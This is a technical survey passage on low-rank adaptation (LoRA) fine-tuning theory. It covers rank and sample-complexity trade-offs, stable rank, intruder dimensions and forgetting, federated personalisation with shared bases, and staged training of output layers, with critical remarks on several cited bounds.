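Rank 1 leaves out the ten weak directions, which adds only 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to the excess risk. Rank 11 could represent the change exactly, but the strongest directions in the noise have singular values of up to about 0.2, so the ten extra directions mostly fit noise. Full fine-tuning estimates 10,000 weights with an error variance of 1/10,000 each, so its excess risk is 1, hardly better than that of the unchanged base model. With 100 times as much data, this would fall to 0.01, below the 0.025 that remains with rank 1 however much data there is.

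*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) proposes a general form of this trade-off for a rank-r update to a d by d matrix. Let r* be the rank of the best update. If r is below r*, the missing directions leave an error that more data cannot remove. If r is at least r*, the solution with the lowest training loss has an excess risk of order rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, so the risk grows with any rank beyond r*. Adding a nuclear-norm penalty keeps the order at r*d/n. Weight decay on the factors acts much like this penalty, so it may also limit the excess risk in ordinary LoRA runs. The results assume that the loss is roughly quadratic near the best update.

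The paper also states a lower bound of order rd/n for every method that returns an update of rank at most r. This would include the nuclear-norm method, so the bound contradicts that method's better rate when r is much larger than r*. A lower bound of order r*d/n would be consistent with both upper bounds.

In the paper's 168 training runs with the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, validation loss fell and then rose as rank increased in all three set-ups, and the rise was statistically significant in two. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a similar case with the model Phi3 and 15,000 examples, where raising the rank from 16 to 32 lowered mean accuracy on eight reasoning tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%. A learning rate that suited only the lower rank could also cause such a drop. In the larger experiments of Biderman and colleagues, higher ranks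 did better, as we would expect when there is enough data to determine more directions.

### Stable rank and validation accuracy

A trained update may rely on far fewer directions than its rank allows. The stable rank estimates how many it uses by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. An update with one singular value of 1 and fifteen of 0.1 has rank 16 but a stable rank of 1.15.

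In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025), Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three GLUE tasks. They raised the LoRA rank from 1 to the full width of the layer and chose the best learning rate for each setting. The stable rank of the update grew much more slowly than the LoRA rank and stayed within a narrow range.

At full rank, LoRA can represent every update that full fine-tuning can, and for a square matrix it trains twice as many parameters. Even so, it often failed to approach the updates that full fine-tuning learned. The restriction must then come from how gradient descent updates the product BA, so counting parameters would not reveal it.

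Awofeso and colleagues also found that validation accuracy was high while the stable rank of the adapted weight stayed near that of the base weight, but accuracy fell once the stable rank passed a threshold that depended on the task and the model. They conclude that LoRA works well because training keeps the update effectively low-rank. However, the evidence is a correlation. The stable rank also drifted further with longer training, so overtraining could have caused both the drift and the loss of accuracy. Separating these explanations would require controlling the stable rank directly.

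### Equal accuracy, different weights

Two models can do equally well on new examples of a task and still differ in what they have kept from pretraining. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a threshold. Among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and fully fine-tuned models had almost none. LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics with LoRA had none at rank 2048.

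Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa as the loss on pretraining text. Across runs with different learning rates, this loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the number of intruder dimensions. The correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and test accuracy on the new task was weak and not statistically significant. As Biderman and colleagues had found, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning. This was true even when both reached the same accuracy, but at high learning rates LoRA forgot more.

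Experimental evidence suggests that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In one LLaMA2-7B model, reducing it to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

Forgetting can build up over several tasks. In one experiment, RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, and each LoRA module was merged into the model before the next task began. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The lowest ranks, which train the fewest parameters, did worst.

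*VeFA* (2025) also finds intruder dimensions on GLUE tasks, but shows that having more of them doesn't always mean a larger total size. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the pretrained singular values to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. A low-rank update concentrates its size in a few directions. An update of norm 1 has strength 1 in a single direction if it is rank-1, but a strength of 1/64 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 4096. Full fine-tuning stays below the threshold because it spreads its update over many directions.

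The predicted thresholds were within a factor of two of the measured ones in 82% of layers. A constant guess for each module, chosen using that module's measured thresholds, would have done as well. The theory's ranking of layers also separated those with intruders from those without fairly well. At rank 256, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral, so LoRA does not always produce intruders. Limiting the strength of the update in each layer reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without loss on the new task.

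*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* studies features of the data rather than directions in the weights. It finds that full fine-tuning tends to rely on simple features, while LoRA tends to rely on features that were common in pretraining. This is consistent with intruder dimensions, because a new direction in a weight matrix can still respond to a familiar feature.

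### What the bounds leave out about the optimiser

Most of these bounds do not depend on how the module was trained. Zhu and colleagues count the bits that the factors could hold, Kratsios and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every possible training algorithm at once, and Arunan J assumes that training reaches the lowest possible training loss. At the same rank and precision, the bound is therefore the same for joint and alternating updates, and for plain gradient descent and Adam.

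The original bound of Xu and Raginsky could distinguish joint from alternating training, because I depends on how much information about the training set each algorithm puts into the module. That is very hard to measure for a large model, and replacing it with the storage limit gives both methods the same bound. Compression bounds could differ for two finished modules if one compressed better, but they can be computed only after training. For now, the way to find out which method generalises better is to tune each separately and compare their losses on new data at the same training loss.

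## What changes when the base or the output layer is trained too

Freezing the base saves memory but changes the optimisation problem. With only one task, unfreezing the base makes the module redundant. If several tasks or users share a base and each has a private module, the base and the modules have different roles, and training both can help. Training the base together with a new output layer can damage good features in the base, because the new layer starts from random values.

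### One task makes the module redundant

Let f be the loss as a function of the adapted weight, and suppose we train W, A and B together in f(W + BA), with s = 1. The blocks (W, A, B) give the same model as (W + BA, 0, 0), so W alone can represent everything the three blocks can, and the lowest possible loss is the same as in full fine-tuning. After training, we can merge the module into W and discard it.

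Unfreezing W also removes the stationary points that LoRA's product form adds, such as the one at the origin. The gradient for W is G itself, so a point is stationary only if G is zero. A local minimum in (W, A, B) must also be a local minimum of full fine-tuning, because changing W alone can reach every nearby weight.

The module still affects the path. One joint step changes the adapted weight by

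−η(G + BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²·G(BA)ᵀG,

which at LoRA's usual start is −ηG(I + A₀ᵀA₀). The module lengthens the step along r random input directions, and there is no reason to prefer a higher learning rate in those directions. It can also force a lower rate overall. In the one-number model with a trainable weight w, the loss is ½(w + ba − t)² and its largest curvature at a minimum is 1 + a² + b². With a = 10 and b = 0, the learning rate must stay below about 0.02, whereas training w alone is stable up to 2.

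### Several tasks give the base its own job

With several tasks, one shared W cannot replace every task's module, because different tasks require different weights. In *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) study a linear model in which task t has the target W* + U_t*U_t*ᵀ, where W* is common to all T tasks and each U_t* has k columns. They assume unlimited data and that the columns of all the U_t*, taken together, are linearly independent.

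Training only W on all the tasks gives W* plus the average of the task-specific changes. This average has rank kT, so a new task needs a module of rank k(T + 1) for an exact fit. With k = 8 and T = 10 training tasks, the module needs rank 88.

The alternative trains W jointly with one private module per task:

minimise ½ Σ_t ‖W* + U_t*U_t*ᵀ − W − U_tU_tᵀ‖² over W and all U_t.

With one task, the loss can again be zero for any W that the module can compensate for. If there are three or more tasks, the loss is zero only if W = W* and every module matches its task, so adapting to a new task needs only rank k.

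Training W alone on more tasks raises the rank needed to fit a new task exactly. Block and colleagues also conclude that it raises the error on the new task, but at a fixed rank this is not always true. If the tasks' changes are orthogonal and all their nonzero singular values are 1, a rank-k module leaves a loss of k/(2T) on the new task, which falls as T grows.

Training the base weights W and the modules jointly is harder to analyse than training either alone. With the modules fixed, the loss is convex in W, and with W fixed, it splits into separate factorisation problems. In joint training with two tasks, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum, although W* may not be the only solution. With three or more tasks, Block and colleagues constructed cases with spurious local minima, but plain gradient descent almost never ended in one on randomly drawn tasks. Joint training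 performed better than ordinary retraining when they adapted RoBERTa-large to conversations by different personas.

### Joint or alternating updates with a shared base

Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, analyse the same division in federated learning. Each of n clients has private parameters Φᵢ, and all of them share W. In every round, m randomly chosen clients train both blocks and return only their new W, which the server averages. The two algorithms differ in what a client does:

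- FedSim updates W and Φᵢ jointly at every local step.
- FedAlt first takes several steps in Φᵢ with W fixed, then several in W with the new Φᵢ fixed.

The theory assumes that each block's gradient is smooth in both blocks. Let L_W and L_Φ be the smoothness constants within each block, and L_c the larger of the two constants that limit how much one block's gradient changes when the other block moves. The coupling between the blocks is

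χ = L_c / √(L_W·L_Φ).

For both algorithms, a weighted average of the squared gradient norms falls like √(N/T) over T rounds, apart from faster-shrinking terms. Only the noise N differs. Write σ_W² and σ_Φ² for the variances of the mini-batch gradients and δ² for the disagreement between clients about the gradient for W. Then

N_alternating = (δ²(1 − m/n) + σ_W²)/L_W + σ_Φ²(m + χ²(n − m))/(n·L_Φ)

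N_joint = (1 + χ²)·[(δ²(1 − m/n) + σ_W²)/L_W + σ_Φ²m/(n·L_Φ)].

Subtracting one from the other shows that alternation has the better bound when

σ_Φ²(1 − 2m/n)/L_Φ < (σ_W² + δ²(1 − m/n))/L_W.

Pillutla and colleagues print an extra factor of 1/m on the right side of the condition, which does not follow from these noise terms. If at least half of the clients take part in each round, the left side is zero or negative, so the condition holds whenever the right side is positive. It also holds when clients compute nearly exact private gradients, which is realistic if each client has little data. Joint updates have the better bound when few clients take part and their private gradients are very noisy.

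With exact private gradients, joint updates need 1 + χ² times as many rounds for the same leading term. In the one-number model with a trainable w, the local value of χ is exactly 1 at every minimum, which would mean twice as many rounds. However, the theorems do not strictly cover LoRA modules, because the theorems' smoothness assumption fails unless the factors stay bounded.

In the experiments, the choice of schedule made little difference. All runs started from a model that the clients had already trained together. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

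| Task and private part | Private part only | Alternating | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, adapters | 24.71 | 24.82 | 24.74 |
| Next-word prediction, first transformer layer | 24.96 | 24.44 | 24.81 |
| Landmark photographs, adapters | 63.86 | 66.41 | 66.35 |
| Landmark photographs, output layer | 53.21 | 56.64 | 56.24 |
| Handwritten characters, adapters | 93.66 | 94.13 | 94.07 |

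Alternating updates beat joint updates in eight of nine combinations of task and private part, by 0.02 to 0.40 points, and lost in the other by 0.37. Pillutla and colleagues recommend alternating updates as the default but add that joint updates do little harm. Zhu and colleagues compared the same two algorithms in their federated test of the cross-curvature criterion.

Whether the shared part keeps training can matter more than the schedule. With adapters on the landmark photographs, unfreezing the shared part added about 2.5 points, about forty times the difference between the schedules. On next-word prediction with a private first layer, freezing the shared part gave the best result. Even where personalisation raised average test accuracy, it lowered accuracy for some clients, mostly those with little data.

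### Private LoRA modules on a shared base

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) applies this design to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each client trains W and a private LoRA module jointly and sends only the change in W to the server, so it sends as much data as in full fine-tuning.

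The aim is for the modules to absorb what the clients disagree about. Let κ² be the average squared difference between a client's gradient for the base and the mean gradient, and let κ_eff² be the same quantity once every client has fitted its module perfectly. The convergence bound contains κ_eff² instead of κ², plus a term Cε because real modules are only partly fitted. For E local steps and a smoothness constant L, the bound improves if

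16L²η²E(κ² − κ_eff²) > Cε.

The theorem's limit on η keeps the multiplier in front of the bracket below 1/(4E), which is 1/12 for the three local steps used in the experiments. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the gain further but does not shrink C. The proof also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the module's parameters. This condition fails where both low-rank factors are zero, unless the module is already optimal there.

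The experiments are small, with five clients, 120 preference pairs per client and the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2. The private modules lowered the gradient norm, but training loss and accuracy stayed similar to those of ordinary federated training. The clients' disagreement fell by 85–90% during training, though Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that part of this drop reflects general training progress. They measured accuracy on the training pairs, so the results give little evidence about performance on new data.

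Other designs keep more of the base fixed. *FedLAFP* (2026) freezes it and trains a shared LoRA module jointly with a private module on each client. The shared module takes over the role of W, so the clients exchange far fewer numbers. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) treats the common base as an unknown matrix and studies which clients can usefully collaborate. It assumes that collaborating clients share the row space of A, so their modules respond to the same input directions.

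### How a random output layer damages good features

A model that classifies texts or images usually needs a new output layer, which starts at random values. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the resulting problem with a two-layer linear model, vᵀFx. The matrix F computes the pretrained features and the vector v is the new output layer. For one example with target y and squared loss, the gradient for F is

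−2(y − vᵀFx)·v·xᵀ.

Because of the factor v, the output layer determines how the features change, although at first it contains no information about the task. The factor xᵀ restricts changes in F to the span of the training inputs, so Fu keeps its pretrained value for any direction u orthogonal to all of them.

Training both layers can fit the training data but make the model worse on other inputs. In a small example, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the single pretrained feature, F = (1, 1), is already perfect, so the best output weight v is 1. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0. Training v alone gives v = 1, which is correct for every input. Training both layers with very small steps from v = 0 keeps F₁² − v² at 1, while fitting the data requires vF₁ = 1, so the result is F₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The training loss is zero, but for the input (0, 1) the model returns 0.79 instead of 1.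 Starting from v = 2, it would return 1.82.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error for inputs outside the span of the training data. The bound grows with the mismatch between the starting output layer and the best one, and it is positive if the pretrained features are good enough. It holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. To predict correctly outside that span, the output layer v must reach its best value, but moving it there also changes the features for the training inputs.

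### Fitting the output layer first

The remedy is to train the output layer on frozen features first, then train the whole model from there. In the example, v starts the second stage at 1, so the error is already zero and F does not move. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method works when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case training the output layer alone would be enough. They do not prove an upper bound on the method's error when the features are imperfect.

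The experiments tested the method on image classifiers, using ten test sets from shifted distributions, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Same distribution | Shifted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| All layers from a random output layer | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

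Staged training matched or beat training all layers at once on all ten shifted test sets. The first stage adds little computation, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Freezing the features lost its advantage over training all layers at once when the shift was tiny or the pretrained features were weaker, as the theory predicts.

The measured feature changes support staged training more clearly than they support the mechanism in the linear model. On one animal dataset, staged training changed the features less than a tenth as much as training all layers at once. In the linear model, directions outside the training data do not move at all, but when all layers were trained at once, features moved almost as much for images from a shifted distribution (0.0167 on average) as for images from the training distribution (0.0188).

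### Staged training with LoRA

BA changes the features even when W₀ is frozen, so a LoRA module behind a random output layer receives the same misleading signal, filtered through A₀. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analyse this case in the kernel regime and find a second reason why staged training helps. If the output layer V becomes c times larger, a given prediction error changes the features c times as much but the outputs c² times as much through those features. With a larger V, training can therefore correct the outputs while changing the features less.

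The first stage produces such a large V because making predictions more confident keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the first stage raised the norm of RoBERTa-base's output layer from 0.78 to 31. The features then moved 4.6 on average during rank-8 LoRA, compared with 10.6 when LoRA started from a random output layer. The larger norm also made the model overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 18.1 points, compared with 11.9 without the first stage. Rescaling the outputs after training reduced both gaps to about 6 points.

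Tomihari and Sato also prove that, at the start of training, the feature part of LoRA's kernel is close to a constant multiple of that of full fine-tuning. Their probability bound is

1 − 4·exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4),

where ε sets the permitted error. Since ε² − ε³ is at most 4/27 for positive ε, the bound is negative below rank 38 and says nothing about the rank-8 modules in their experiments. The measured kernels of the two methods did have similar shapes, so the conclusion may hold at lower ranks than the proof covers.

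### When the base lacks a feature

Staged training works less well when the task needs a feature that the base has not learned. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that already has m of the m + 1 neurons it needs. In the first stage, the output layer compensates for the missing neuron by giving the others the wrong weights. As the network learns the new neuron in the second stage, these weights have to change again and the old features change with them, so the first stage only delays the damage to those features.

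One solution is to train the output layer so much faster than the neurons that it stays fitted throughout. In the limit where the ratio of the two learning rates is infinite and the new neuron is vanishingly small, the old neurons stay fixed while the new one learns. If the features are orthonormal and the input dimension d is at least of order m², a number of examples proportional to d suffices to find the new feature, however many features the base already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least of order md examples.

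In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, staged training did well at first but then damaged the features about as much as training all layers at the same rate. Training the output layer at a higher rate almost completely avoided this damage, though it needed more epochs. Both methods reached nearly zero training loss, so they differed in which solution they found.

Boursier and Flammarion note that LoRA could also solve their task. Freezing the old neurons and their output weights would leave only one new neuron to learn. This would preserve the old features without specially chosen learning rates, provided that the output layer does not have to be learned from scratch.
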